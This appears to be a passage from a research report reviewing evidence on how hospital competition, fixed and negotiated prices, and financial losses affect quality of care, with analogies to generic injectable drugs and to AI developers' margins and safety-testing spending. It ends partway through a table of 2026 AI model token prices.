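Gaynor and colleagues ran their analysis on 2001 and 2003, as if the reform had come between those years, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that a long-standing difference between cities and other places explains their findings. Their heart-attack result depends on adjustments for patients, staffing and the health of the local population. Without these adjustments, the estimated effect on deaths in hospital is less than half as large and could be due to chance, but the effect on deaths in any location within 30 days remains statistically significant.

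Gravelle and colleagues compared English hospitals within a single year, 2008/9. More competition was associated with lower death rates on some measures, but also with higher readmission rates on some measures and less satisfied patients. These results were similarly fragile, changing with how the researchers adjusted for London and for the number of people living nearby. They acknowledge that a comparison within one year can't establish cause, so it doesn't refute the before-and-after studies. They thought those studies might also be sensitive to such choices.

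The English results were controversial from the start. *Competition in healthcare can help to save lives, study concludes* (O'Dowd, 2011) reported that academics and health policy experts questioned how Cooper, Gibbons and their co-authors had interpreted their findings. A commentator from the Health Foundation, a British charity, said both English teams had made "heroic but dubious assumptions", including that routine records identify heart attacks reliably and that researchers can fully adjust for how ill patients were. The commentator thought competition might have a marginal benefit at best.

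Changes in how hospitals recorded illness probably don't explain the result. The new payment system gave hospitals a reason to record patients as sicker than before, because the fixed price rose with severity, and this would make the same number of deaths look like better care. But Cooper and colleagues got nearly the same estimate when they made no adjustment for patients' other illnesses, age or income.

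### Marginal constituencies as a natural experiment

*The Impact of Competition on Management Quality* (Bloom, Propper and colleagues, 2015) uses election results to separate the effect of competition from other differences between places. In England, the central government decides which public hospitals open and close. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so governments rarely do it in marginal constituencies, where the governing party expects a close race. These areas therefore keep more hospitals for a reason unrelated to their quality.

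Political marginality can therefore serve as an *instrument*, something that affects the number of hospitals in an area but has no other connection with their quality. If hospitals in marginal areas are better managed, competition is the likely reason. The researchers measured management with a survey method that two of them first used in 2004 on 732 manufacturing firms, as they explain in Microeconomic Insights' *Healthcare*.

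Bloom and colleagues found that competition improved hospital management, and that better management was associated with fewer deaths. In an early version of the study, which Cooper and colleagues cite, hospitals with management one standard deviation better had heart-attack death rates 0.66 percentage points lower. Better management could explain how competition for patients with planned admissions also helps people who arrive by ambulance.

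The instrument fails if politicians favour marginal constituencies in other ways. If they also gave hospitals there more money, for instance, that could explain the better management. The method also compares areas with more and fewer hospitals, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the 2006 reform.

Cooper, Gibbons and their co-authors used the distances from family doctors to nearby hospitals as an instrument for competition. Suppose two doctors each have a hospital 5 kilometres away. The next three hospitals are 15, 20 and 30 kilometres from the first doctor, but all within 10 kilometres of the second. The second doctor's patients have closer alternatives, so their nearest hospital faces more competition. Hospital sites have changed little since the National Health Service began in 1948, so recent quality is unlikely to have determined these distances. The estimated effect of competition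 more than doubled with this method, but the estimate was less precise, and its difference from the main estimate could have been due to chance.

### Patients who choose their hospital

Most of this evidence comes from heart attacks, so it depends on Gaynor and Town's argument that effort spreads through a hospital. Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, objected that researchers had not explained how this happens. They relied on correlations between heart-attack deaths and other outcomes and treated the hospital as a "black box". The findings on management provide part of the explanation.

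Heart-attack deaths are only weakly correlated with all hospital deaths. Cooper and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33 and Gaynor and colleagues report about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Even at 0.33, one measure accounts for only about a ninth of the variation in the other. Gravelle and colleagues compared 16 measures of quality across English hospitals and found that many were unrelated.

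Effort therefore seems to spread unevenly through hospitals, which also weakens the comparison with people harmed by an AI model whose developer they never chose.

Planned surgery tests the theory more directly, because patients choose where to have it. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) found that the 2006 reform lowered the quality of hip and knee replacements at hospitals with more rivals and had no effect on heart bypass surgery. Matthew Skellern also found no gain from competition, using patients' own reports of their health before and after planned operations.

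American evidence is similar. In *Hospital Competition, Quality, and Expenditures in the US Medicare Population*, Colla, Bynum and colleagues studied 306 regional hospital markets, using differences in travel time as an instrument for concentration. More competition was associated with better heart-attack care on some measures but not others. It was essentially unrelated to the quality of hip and knee replacements, where the researchers expected competition to be strongest.

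So competition seems to help patients who can't choose their hospital and to do little for those who can, nearly the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. One explanation is that hospitals earn too little on some planned operations to want more of them. Another is that something other than competition reduced heart-attack deaths in and around cities. Deaths from other causes also fell, which counts against explanations that concern only heart-attack treatment, but not against a broader improvement in city hospitals.

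Recent reviews have not resolved the conflict. The OECD concluded in 2026 that competition improves quality when prices are above cost, with positive results for emergency care and more mixed ones for planned procedures. It drew on a 2026 review by Carol Propper, who co-wrote two of the favourable English studies, and a 2022 review by Siciliani, Chalkley and Gravelle, two of whom co-wrote the study that found lower quality in hip and knee surgery. The evidence on family doctors is thinner but suggests that competition improves some aspects of service, such as waiting times. The main change since the 2011 dispute is that direct evidence now supports the doubts about planned care.

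### When the price doesn't cover the cost

If a hospital receives $9,000 for an operation that costs it $10,000, it loses another $10,000 when better quality attracts 10 more patients. Stronger competition increases the loss, because the same improvement attracts more patients. Gravelle and colleagues note that only other pressures, such as regulators' sanctions and malpractice suits, would then keep quality up.

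A hospital gains by attracting another patient if the fixed price exceeds the cost of treating that patient, which can be far below the average cost. Gravelle and colleagues report that Norway's fixed price covers only around 40 to 60 percent of average cost. If an average operation costs $10,000 but $7,000 of that pays for buildings and equipment the hospital already has, one more operation costs $3,000. A fixed price of $5,000, half the average cost, would still leave a margin of $2,000.

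Colla and colleagues examined groups of Medicare patients who differ in how profitable they are and in how freely they choose a hospital. Heart-attack patients generally earn American hospitals a profit. Dementia patients earn them little or lose them money, and they received worse care where hospitals faced more competition. One possible reason is that hospitals facing more competition try to discourage patients who lose them money.

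Losses may also explain the unfavourable results in Los Angeles and in English hip and knee surgery. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani thought hospitals probably lost more on hip and knee replacements than on bypass operations. In both places, though, the researchers proposed the low price as an explanation, and other local conditions might also have produced the result. The dementia result is stronger evidence because the researchers compared patients whose care had different margins under the same payer.

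Competition therefore seems to raise quality only when the price is above cost, and even then it doesn't always. For heart-attack patients, who were profitable, competition improved only some measures of care. The evidence that competition raises quality at a fixed price is moderately strong for emergency care and weak for planned care.

The most relevant finding for AI developers is that more competition did not generally make care worse when prices were fixed. Most of the exceptions involve patients on whom hospitals probably lost money. This pattern fits the view that low margins can weaken the incentive to invest in quality, but it does not show what happens when competition itself lowers margins.

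## Hospital competition when prices are negotiated

In the two-firm model with free prices, competition leaves quality unchanged if it makes buyers equally more willing to switch over price and over quality. When hospitals negotiate their prices, the effect of competition on quality should therefore depend on what buyers can observe. England provided a test in the 1990s, when buyers could compare prices but had no data on patient survival at each hospital.

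### The English internal market

In 1991 the government split the National Health Service into buyers and sellers. Hospitals became separate public bodies that sold care under annual contracts. Some buyers were district health authorities, each responsible for the people of one area. The others were family doctors who had volunteered to hold a budget for their own patients and could keep any savings they invested in their practices. Patients had little choice of buyer because they had little choice of family doctor.

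Hospitals were supposed to charge their average cost plus 6 percent. In *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*, Propper, Burgess and Green (2000) thought that hospitals probably set prices roughly in line with average cost overall, which the government could check, but not in each specialty. A hospital that has to cover its average cost can undercut its rivals only by lowering that cost, and one way to do so is to spend less on care. The rule also makes the budget effect an unlikely explanation for differences between areas, since hospitals were meant to earn about the same small surplus however many rivals they had.

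Propper, Burgess and Green studied about 200 hospitals between 1995 and 1998, and counted hospitals within a 30-minute drive of each other as rivals. On average, 19 percent of heart-attack patients aged 50 and over died in hospital within 30 days. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition raised that figure by 0.9 percentage points, a small effect equal to about a fifth of the typical difference between hospitals.

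The result could also arise because hospitals with many rivals tend to be in inner cities, where people are poorer and sicker. The researchers adjusted for the age and sex of each hospital's patients and for local unemployment, but they had no records of how ill individual patients were.

In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) used changes in policy to test whether inner-city poverty explained the extra deaths. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for the next two years and then discouraged it. If poverty were the cause, the gap in deaths between areas should have stayed about the same throughout. According to a summary of the 2003 version of the study, the gap was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. In that version, the extra deaths over the whole period more than cancelled the gains from better medical technology, a much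 larger effect than the earlier study found. The evidence that competition raised deaths in England is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much it raised them.

Waiting times, by contrast, fell where competition was stronger. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals in competitive areas had cut aspects of quality that nobody measured. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but the government did not publish hospitals' heart-attack death rates until 1999, when the internal market was already being wound down.

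The researchers caution that hospitals may have neglected emergencies such as heart attacks while improving care for patients who could go elsewhere, in which case overall quality might have risen.

After 2006, when the government fixed prices, heart-attack deaths fell faster in competitive areas. Fixed prices may explain this reversal, but buyers could also now see hospitals' death rates, which had become public since the earlier reform. Comparing the two English reforms therefore can't show how much each change mattered.

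### Which patients New Jersey's reform harmed

Until 1992, New Jersey set the rates hospitals charged. A new law then let hospitals and insurers negotiate them, with 1993 as a transition year. *Market Reform in New Jersey and Quality of Care* (Volpp, Williams and Pauly, 2003) examines 286,640 heart-attack admissions in New Jersey and neighbouring New York, which regulated hospital rates until 1997. It compares 1990 to 1992 with 1994 to 1996.

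Among insured patients, deaths stopped falling in New Jersey while they kept falling in New York, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Uninsured patients, about 6 percent of the New Jersey total, did clearly worse than those in New York:

| Uninsured heart-attack patients who died in hospital | 1992 | 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 7.8% | 8.3% | +0.5 points |
| New York | 12% | 8% | −4 points |

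After adjusting for age, sex and other illnesses, the researchers estimated the relative increase in New Jersey at 41 to 57 percent, or about 99 extra deaths.

Hospitals do not compete for patients who can't pay, so the incentive effect explains little about their care. Before the reform, much of the money for that care came from a 19 percent surcharge on every hospital bill. The new law cut this subsidy, and state funding for charity care fell from $700 million in 1992 to $350 million in 1996. Hospitals had to cover the rest from what they earned on other patients, just as insurers were starting to bargain those earnings down. The harm fell on people whose care doesn't pay for itself, as the budget effect predicts.

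It is unclear how much of the harm came from price competition, because halving the subsidy could have hurt uninsured patients even if no hospital had faced a rival. Gaynor and Town also point out that the study has no evidence on whether deregulation lowered hospital prices.

Another reason for doubt is that uninsured patients in New York started with a much higher death rate, as the table shows, so they had more room to improve. By 1996 the two states were almost level. But Volpp and colleagues found that national trends resembled New York's, which makes it less likely that New York was the unusual state. They also found a plausible mechanism in the use of cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Before the reform, 36.4 percent of uninsured patients in New Jersey had the procedure. Its use among them then grew by 9 to 17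 percentage points less than in New York. Insured patients had a smaller slowdown.

Volpp, Ketcham and colleagues (2005) extended the comparison to other illnesses in patients under 65. Deaths from heart attack, heart failure and stroke rose in New Jersey relative to New York, especially among the uninsured, but deaths from four other conditions did not. For all the conditions together, the differences between the states could have been chance. Insured patients fared better in the parts of New Jersey where hospitals had less competition. This is better evidence against price competition than the deaths among the uninsured, because a cut in charity funding should mainly affect the uninsured. It isn't conclusive, since hospitals in competitive areas may also have treated more uninsured patients and lost more of that funding.

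### Insurers as buyers

Several American studies found that patients did better where hospitals competed for private insurers' business. Gowrisankaran and Town's *Competition, Payers, and Hospital Quality* (2002) examined hospitals in Los Angeles County and found that competition was associated with worse outcomes for Medicare patients but better outcomes for patients of health maintenance organisations (HMOs). An increase in a hospital's market power over HMO patients from the median to the top quarter was associated with about 22 percent more heart-attack deaths among them. Pneumonia deaths were 7 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. Town and Vistnes had found that HMOs in the same city and period paid a hospital less when they could easily replace it, so competition for HMO patients seemed to reduce both prices and deaths.

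Gowrisankaran and Town's explanation is that hospitals compete for a place in an insurer's network. An insurer choosing hospitals a year in advance can compare them if it wants to, unlike a patient in an ambulance.

Their figures don't separate the two kinds of competition well, though, because a hospital with many rivals for Medicare patients usually has many rivals for other patients too. About 90 percent of the variation in the measure of market power for one group of patients could be predicted from the measures for the others. A 10 percent rise in the Medicare measure went with 3.5 percent fewer heart-attack deaths, while the same rise in the measure for health maintenance organisations went with 3.4 percent more. When two measures are this closely related, an error in the estimated effect of one tends to come with an opposite error in the other. The combined estimate is more reliable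 than either one alone, and it was that competition made almost no difference to heart-attack deaths.

Gaynor and Town review other studies from this period, which disagree:

- Sohn and Rathouz found fewer deaths after angioplasty, a procedure to widen blocked arteries, at Californian hospitals with more competition.
- Escarce and colleagues studied six conditions and found fewer deaths in competitive markets in California and New York, but not in Wisconsin.
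- Rogowski and colleagues found fewer deaths in competitive Californian markets for at least three of the same six conditions, though not for heart attacks.
- Mukamel and colleagues looked at California in the 1980s, when insurers first began to choose hospitals by price. Competition led hospitals to spend less on clinical care, and lower spending went with more deaths.
- Mutter and colleagues compared 38 measures of quality with 12 measures of competition across many states and found relationships in both directions, as well as many cases of none.

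Gaynor and Town are not surprised by this disagreement, because competition can change the price elasticity more in one market and the quality elasticity more in another, and few studies have measured either. In one of those few studies, Howard estimated the quality elasticity from where American patients went for kidney transplants. He put it at 0.12 on average and 0.22 for privately insured patients, so a 10 percent change in quality would change a hospital's patient numbers by only about 1 or 2 percent. Gaynor and Town suspect that the estimate is too low, because Howard ignored differences in what patients paid. Even if the elasticity were twice as high, a hospital would attract few extra patients by making a costly improvement in quality.

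Competition can also improve care without changing what any hospital spends. When Pennsylvania removed its limits on which hospitals could offer heart bypass surgery, Cutler and colleagues found that the best surgeons gained market share in areas where new programmes won a substantial part of the market. Average quality rose because more patients were treated by better surgeons.

### What happens when hospitals merge

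If thin margins damage quality, mergers should improve it, because they remove a rival and usually raise prices. *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing 246 American hospitals that another hospital or hospital system acquired between 2009 and 2013 with 1,986 whose ownership did not change.

Death rates and readmissions did not change detectably. Patients' ratings of their stay got slightly worse, by 0.17 standard deviations in Stanley's account of the results. Acquired hospitals improved on a set of clinical routines, such as giving the right medicine on time, but the improvement began before the acquisition, so it can't be attributed to the change in ownership.

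This finding counts against the claim that higher margins lead to better quality. Earlier research had shown that mergers raise prices, as Harvard Medical School noted when it announced the findings, yet patients got no measurable improvement in care for the extra money. The two-firm model with free prices predicts roughly this result. The fall in patients' ratings also fits the English evidence on waiting times, since in both cases the quality that patients notice was better where there was more competition.

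The study is a less direct test than it first appears. Its death and readmission rates came from Medicare claims, according to a summary by NIHCM, a health policy foundation. Medicare's prices are fixed, so higher private prices would benefit Medicare patients only if hospitals spent the extra money on everyone's care. Also, when a distant hospital system acquires a local hospital, the town still has as many competing hospitals as before.

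Older merger studies are no more encouraging, although few could have detected a modest effect. Gaynor and Town report that Ho and Hamilton examined 130 mergers in the early 1990s and found no change in deaths from heart attack or stroke, but some mergers led to more readmissions and earlier discharge of newborns. Capps found 12 extra deaths per 1,000 heart patients in the year after mergers in New York State, but the effect disappeared when he chose the comparison hospitals differently. Romano and Balan studied a merger of two hospitals near Chicago. Deaths from heart attack, pneumonia and stroke rose at one of them compared with other hospitals, while bedsores became less common at both.

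Mergers could also help patients in a way unrelated to margins, because surgical teams that operate more often tend to get better results and a merger can bring more operations to one hospital. One study in the review estimated that restricting bypass surgery in California to hospitals that did at least 200 operations a year would cut the death rate from 2.5 to 2.05 percent. If some of the merged hospitals improved this way, the loss of competition may have done more harm than the overall results suggest. The same effect could make competition look harmful, because rivals split the patients between them. But the English results held when Propper, Burgess and Gossage accounted for the number of patients at each hospital.

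### Whether expensive hospitals are better

In *Do Higher-Priced Hospitals Deliver Higher-Quality Care?*, Cooper, Doyle and colleagues (2022) asked whether patients are more likely to survive at hospitals that charge more. A simple comparison would mislead if sicker patients went to expensive hospitals, so the researchers relied on ambulance assignments. Which ambulance company answers a call is close to random, and each company tends to take patients to particular hospitals. Similar patients can therefore end up at hospitals with very different prices because different companies collected them.

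The data covered 202,408 emergency admissions of privately insured adults under 65. Going to a hospital whose prices were two standard deviations higher raised spending by about half and cut the death rate by one percentage point, or more than a third. The death rate fell only in the less concentrated markets. In the more concentrated ones, spending was still higher at expensive hospitals, but patients were no more likely to survive.

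TechTarget's *High Hospital Prices Do Not Always Lead to Better Health Outcomes* reports that the line between more and less concentrated markets was an HHI of 4,000. A town with three equal hospitals has an HHI of 3,333, so it counts as less concentrated. Evidently, competition can connect price with quality even when there are few sellers. In the less concentrated markets, the extra spending came to about $1.09 million for each life saved, far less than the $8.7 million at which the US Environmental Protection Agency values preventing a death.

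The likely explanation is that insurers with alternatives pay more for hospitals where more patients survive, whereas insurers without alternatives pay whatever the hospital asks. High prices in concentrated markets gave hospitals the means to improve, but their patients did no better. A large margin therefore did not by itself produce better care, although more money may still improve care at hospitals that are short of it.

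These findings don't mean that raising a hospital's prices would save lives. Cooper said so in a post quoted by Healthcare Dive, adding that mergers that raise prices don't raise quality. Good hospitals may charge more because they are good. They may also cost more to run, in which case their margins needn't be higher. Even so, the researchers warned that capping prices in competitive markets could lower quality by removing the reward for being better.

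### Generic injectable drugs

Hospitals differ in location and reputation, which protects their margins even when they have rivals. Makers of generic injectable drugs have almost no such protection. These drugs are off-patent medicines that hospitals buy in sterile vials, including many chemotherapy drugs and anaesthetics. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each version as equivalent to the original, so buyers treat the versions as identical and mostly choose the cheapest. If AI models became interchangeable to their customers, their market would look more like the market for these drugs than the market for hospitals.

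Factories that make the same injectable drug can differ in reliability. One manufacturer may replace worn equipment and investigate every fault, while another runs an old production line for as long as it can. A hospital pharmacist comparing their offers sees only the prices. Woodcock and Wosinska, both then at the FDA, argued in *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013) that this is the root cause of shortages. Buyers can't tell which factories are reliable, so they don't pay extra for reliability, and manufacturers compete by holding down costs, including the cost of maintaining quality. The resulting problems may stay hidden for years, until someone finds bacteria or particles in the product and the plant has to stop production.

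The FDA reached a similar conclusion in its 2019 report *Drug Shortages: Root Causes and Potential Solutions*. The agency examined 163 drugs, most of them injectables, that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. In 62 percent of cases, the shortage followed a manufacturing or quality problem. The FDA attributed shortages to weak incentives to make drugs that earn little and a market that doesn't reward manufacturers for investing in reliable production. Prices rarely rose even after a shortage began.

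Both accounts match what the theory predicts when buyers respond to price but hardly to quality. However, the evidence is mostly descriptive. Neither work compares similar factories with high and low margins, so neither can show how much more manufacturers would have spent on quality if they had earned more. Stricter inspections could also close more production lines even if factories were no worse than before.

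A shortage also requires that other manufacturers cannot replace the lost supply. The FDA's third root cause was that logistical and regulatory obstacles slow the market's recovery from a disruption. If a drug has only two or three manufacturers left, one closure can remove much of the supply. Price competition may have driven the others out, but the shortage is then partly a result of having too few competitors.

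Higher prices alone might not have prevented the failures. A manufacturer that earned twice as much per vial would have had more to lose from a shutdown, but it still couldn't have charged extra for a better factory.

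## What hospitals cut when their revenue falls

New Jersey halved its funding for charity care just as it let hospitals negotiate their prices, so it is hard to separate the effect of lost money from the effect of competition. The budget effect, in which less money means less spending on work that doesn't pay for itself, is easier to isolate in hospitals that lost money for reasons unrelated to their rivals. American hospitals have lost money this way when the government cut the prices Medicare pays, when the stock market crashed and when lenders withdrew.

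### Why comparing rich and poor hospitals isn't enough

Patients often fare worse at hospitals that lose money. William Encinosa and Didem Bernard, economists at the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), studied about a million major operations at 176 Florida hospitals between 1996 and 2000. Nearly 9 percent involved a safety problem the hospital could probably have prevented. According to AHRQ's *Patient safety problems increase when hospital profit margins decline over time*, these problems were 12 percent more common in the least profitable quarter of hospitals than in the most profitable quarter. The difference tended to appear a year after the poor financial result, perhaps because cuts in staffing and quality control take time to harm patients.

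A companion study in *Advances in Patient Safety* (2005) looked at elderly Medicare patients in Florida. Those who had surgery at loss-making hospitals were 24.1 percent more likely to die in the hospital than those at hospitals with margins above 10 percent. Since 2.6 percent of all the patients died, the difference is roughly half a percentage point. Hospitals with small profits had no more surgical complications than highly profitable ones, so for complications, running a loss seems to matter more than having a thin margin.

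But poor safety can also cause poor finances. A complication keeps a patient in hospital longer, and a fixed payment may not cover the extra days. A study of more than 2,200 hospitals, discussed on AHRQ's patient-safety website, PSNet, found that financially stronger hospitals had better safety ratings. The researchers suggested that safety improves finances, but according to PSNet, it is equally possible that financially stable hospitals spend more on safety. Bad management could also cause both poor safety and poor finances.

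In the Florida data, the most profitable hospitals spent 7 percent more per patient than the least profitable ones but received 42 percent more, so costly complications probably don't explain the low profits. Good hospitals may still have earned more by negotiating higher prices or attracting better-insured patients.

Other comparisons found little or no link. PSNet's *Hospital financial condition and the quality of patient care* reports that Bazzoli and colleagues found no significant relationship between financial performance and quality at hospitals in 11 states. But Lindrooth, Konetzka and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Profitability of Hospital Admissions on Mortality*, describe the same work as finding that weak cash flow predicted worse safety, while low total margins did not. The distinction makes sense because a hospital can report a loss after writing down the value of an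 old building and still have the cash to pay its nurses. Akinleye, McNutt and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation between hospital finances and quality and safety of patient care*, also found that margins alone predict quality and safety poorly, although stronger overall finances were associated with better patient ratings.

### Medicare's payment cuts of 1997

The Balanced Budget Act of 1997 aimed to reduce Medicare's payments by $116.4 billion over five years. It lowered what Medicare paid for hospital stays by about 5 percent between 1998 and 2000, according to The Incidental Economist's *How Medicare's hospital payment cuts are costly*. In late 1999 Congress softened the law because of concerns that it had cut too deeply, according to MedPAC's *Recent changes in the Medicare program* (2000). The law reduced some hospitals' revenue more than others', so researchers could compare hospitals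 whose losses didn't result from their own poor care.

By 2001, the law was costing the harder-hit hospitals about 4.7 percent of their net revenue and the others about 2.2 percent. These losses were large compared with hospital profits. Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody (2017), in *How do nonprofits respond to negative wealth shocks*, put the average margin of non-profit hospitals a few years later at 2.8 percent of operating costs, before investment income.

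The cuts did not measurably harm heart-attack patients in the first years. Volpp and colleagues compared hospitals under more and less strain from the cuts, using data on 236,506 patients between 1996 and 2001. Hospitals under more strain did not become slower to reopen blocked arteries or less likely to give the recommended medicines. Uninsured patients fared no worse than insured ones. Lindrooth and colleagues cite the study as evidence that neither treatment nor survival got worse. Operating margins fell roughly in line with revenue, which suggests that hospitals at first absorbed much of the loss.

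Shen and Wu (2013), in *Reductions in Medicare Payments and Patient Outcomes*, looked for later effects on patients with heart attacks, heart failure, stroke, pneumonia or hip fractures. Death rates followed similar trends at hospitals with large and small payment cuts before the law and just after it, but the trends later diverged. Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates within a year of admission improved 0.8 to 1.4 percent more slowly at hospitals with large cuts. So care at these hospitals kept improving, but less than it would have with more money. A study that ended in 2001 could easily have missed this slower improvement.

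The delay also makes it less certain that the cuts caused the harm. Similar trends before 1997 are reassuring, but a longer gap between a cut and the harm leaves more time for something else to affect the hospitals that lost the most revenue.

Medicare's earlier move to fixed prices, in the 1980s, had a different effect. Cutler found that lower payments raised deaths within 30 days of admission but not over longer periods. The cuts seem to have hastened deaths that would have occurred within months anyway.

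### Services that depend on other services' profits

Most studies of payment cuts concern heart attacks, which hospitals usually treat at a profit. Lindrooth and colleagues instead compared 21 groups of services, from psychiatry to heart surgery, using 17.2 million Medicare admissions in 1997, 2001 and 2005. In 1997 Medicare paid on average 20.6 percent more than a stay cost the hospital. By 2005 it paid only 1 percent more, because of both the payment cuts and rising costs. Some services lost far more than others:

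| | Medicare payment above cost, 1997 | Medicare payment above cost, 2005 | Deaths within 30 days, 1997 | Deaths within 30 days, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic surgery | 24.3% | −4.6% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Heart and vessel surgery | 37.3% | 10.7% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Psychiatry | 5.4% | −14.9% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Neurology | 11.5% | −1.8% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| **All admissions** | **20.6%** | **1.0%** | **7.9%** | **6.9%** |

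Lindrooth and colleagues estimated that the overall fall in profitability left the death rate one to two percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. (The abstract gives a figure a hundred times smaller, but the tables and the estimate of about 100,000 deaths fit only the larger one.)

The raw figures don't show such an effect. Orthopaedic surgery had the largest fall in profitability, yet its death rate dropped by about a quarter. The estimate therefore depends on the adjustments for how ill patients were and for changes over time, although it remained when the researchers stopped adjusting for each service's own trend. A related study with the same method found no effect on readmissions. An effect of one to two percentage points is also very large against a death rate of about 8 percent, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

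The same fall in profitability raised deaths more than three times as much in services that lost money as in those that still made a profit. Lindrooth and colleagues attribute this to cross-subsidy, in which the profit from one service pays for quality in another. Suppose a hospital earns $5 million a year from heart surgery and spends $1 million of it on a psychiatric ward that loses money. If Medicare pays less for heart surgery, the hospital may cut the ward's staff even though payments for psychiatric care haven't changed.

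This pattern fits the budget effect, but the incentive effect could also produce it, since a hospital has no financial reason to attract patients it loses money on.

In the loss-making services, the link between profitability and deaths was statistically clear only at hospitals in the more profitable half. The researchers suggest that less profitable hospitals had already cut quality to the lowest level they would accept. Their evidence for this is thin, because across all services combined, the estimated effect was nearly as large at the least profitable hospitals (0.94 percentage points) as at the most profitable (1.01 points).

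### What hospitals gave up after the 2008 crash

A stock market loss shrinks a hospital's budget but, unlike a Medicare cut, doesn't make its patients less profitable. Many non-profit hospitals hold large investments, and Dranove, Garthwaite and Ody used the 2008 crash to study what these hospitals did when they lost part of that wealth.

The half of hospitals with the bigger losses lost an average of about 10 percent of a year's operating costs, while the other half lost almost nothing. The losses had no meaningful link with local unemployment, so they reflected how each hospital had invested rather than the local economy. They also lasted, and at the pace of recovery through 2011, hospitals would have needed nearly 35 years to make up the difference.

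In theory, only a hospital that had been giving up profit for the good of its patients should respond to such a loss. The average hospital did not raise its prices or cut charity care. It also spent about as much as before on treating each patient, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for quality. It did cut back on services that tend to lose money, which the researchers measured by tracking trauma centres, emergency psychiatric care, and drug and alcohol treatment. Profitable services such as heart surgery were unaffected.

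Hospitals also spent less on advanced electronic medical records but did not cut staff, according to an earlier version of the study quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Do hospitals cost shift* (2013). By contrast, Dranove and colleagues cite research in which an endowment loss equal to 10 percent of a university's budget reduced the number of tenure-track academics by about 3 percent that year and by about a further 6 percent the year after.

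Spending per patient is an imperfect measure of quality. It includes the cost of buildings and equipment that a hospital can't shed quickly, so it could stay level while care got worse. The researchers got similar results for salaries alone, which makes a large hidden cut in staffing unlikely.

This and the evidence on Medicare suggest that non-profit hospitals respond to a loss in a rough order. They first accept lower profits and draw on savings, then postpone investment and drop services that lose money. They protect staff and routine care for paying patients longest. No study followed the same hospitals through all these stages, so the order is an inference from different hospitals at different times.

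Testing whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon is more like running a trauma centre than offering heart surgery. Such tests cost money and win few customers, so a developer with less to spend might cut them before it cuts spending on product reliability.

Hospitals with the most market power raised prices after the crash and left their services unchanged. If that finding is right, competition makes a loss more damaging, because hospitals with strong rivals can't pass it on to insurers. But the evidence for the price rise is weaker than the evidence for the service cuts. Among nationally ranked hospitals and the main teaching hospitals of medical schools, the price rise appears only after an adjustment for earlier price trends.

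### Cash reserves and non-profit status

Hospitals also borrow, and even one that seeks only profit may cut nursing if it can't renew a loan and needs cash at once.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Nonprofits Save Lives Under Financial Stress*, studied California hospitals whose long-term debt happened to fall due in 2008, when new loans had become expensive. Using 34.2 million patient records from 2004 to 2014, they compared hospitals that had more than a fifth of their long-term debt due that year with hospitals of similar size and indebtedness that had less due. The death rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points more at the hospitals with more debt due, equal to 4 percent of the average rate.

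For-profit hospitals accounted for the increase. Their death rate rose about 0.4 points more than that of non-profits in the same position, where it did not rise. The gap was even larger among patients who came through the emergency department, so changes in patients' choice of hospital are unlikely to explain it. The gap was concentrated among people with public insurance and people with high-risk diagnoses.

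For-profit hospitals also cut spending on medical staff and equipment more than non-profits did. After the 2008 crash, by contrast, non-profits kept their staff. The difference suggests that a sudden need for cash affects patient care faster than a loss of wealth does.

Non-profits may have done better because they had more cash, not because they cared more about patients. American law bars them from paying profits to owners, so they tend to save more. Gao and colleagues found that deaths rose less at hospitals with plenty of cash, and they found no sign that extra donations explained the non-profits' better results.

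The results also held in reverse when borrowing became easier. In 2013 the credit-rating agency S&P began subtracting a borrower's cash from its debt, which let hospitals with large cash holdings borrow more. Deaths then fell at for-profit hospitals but not at non-profits.

Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2024), in *Merchants of Death*, found a similar link between credit and quality by studying bank stress tests. Regulators introduced these tests after the 2008 crisis to check whether large banks could survive another one, and hospitals that borrowed from the tested banks found credit harder to get. These hospitals used their resources more intensively, but more of their patients died or had to return to hospital.

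Non-profit status does not protect every service, though. Gao and colleagues counted deaths only among admitted patients, so their results wouldn't show the harm to someone who went untreated because a hospital had closed its addiction clinic. Non-profits could have kept their own patients safe while dropping the kinds of services that Dranove and colleagues found they cut.

Reserves also run out. Before the crash, the average non-profit hospital's net assets equalled about 60 percent of a year's operating costs. Losing 5 percent of those costs every year would use up the assets in 12 years, and sooner in practice, because they include buildings that a hospital can't easily sell. A lasting fall in revenue may therefore take years to cause harm at a hospital with savings, and perhaps also at an AI developer that has raised billions from investors.

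## Whether competition is reducing AI developers' margins

AI developers cut their prices sharply in 2026, including a run of large cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic between July and September. Price cuts do not necessarily reduce margins. The first premise depends on whether a developer earns less than it would if its rivals were weaker, which may be true even of a developer whose margins are rising. Outsiders can compare the cuts with one developer's accounts because Anthropic filed an S-1 in October, ahead of selling shares to the public.

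### The price cuts of 2026

Developers charge separately for three kinds of token. *Input* tokens are what the customer sends, and *output* tokens are what the model writes. *Cached* tokens are earlier parts of a conversation that the model rereads at a discount. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists these prices in dollars per million tokens:

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached |
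|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI's small model) | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (a larger model) | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
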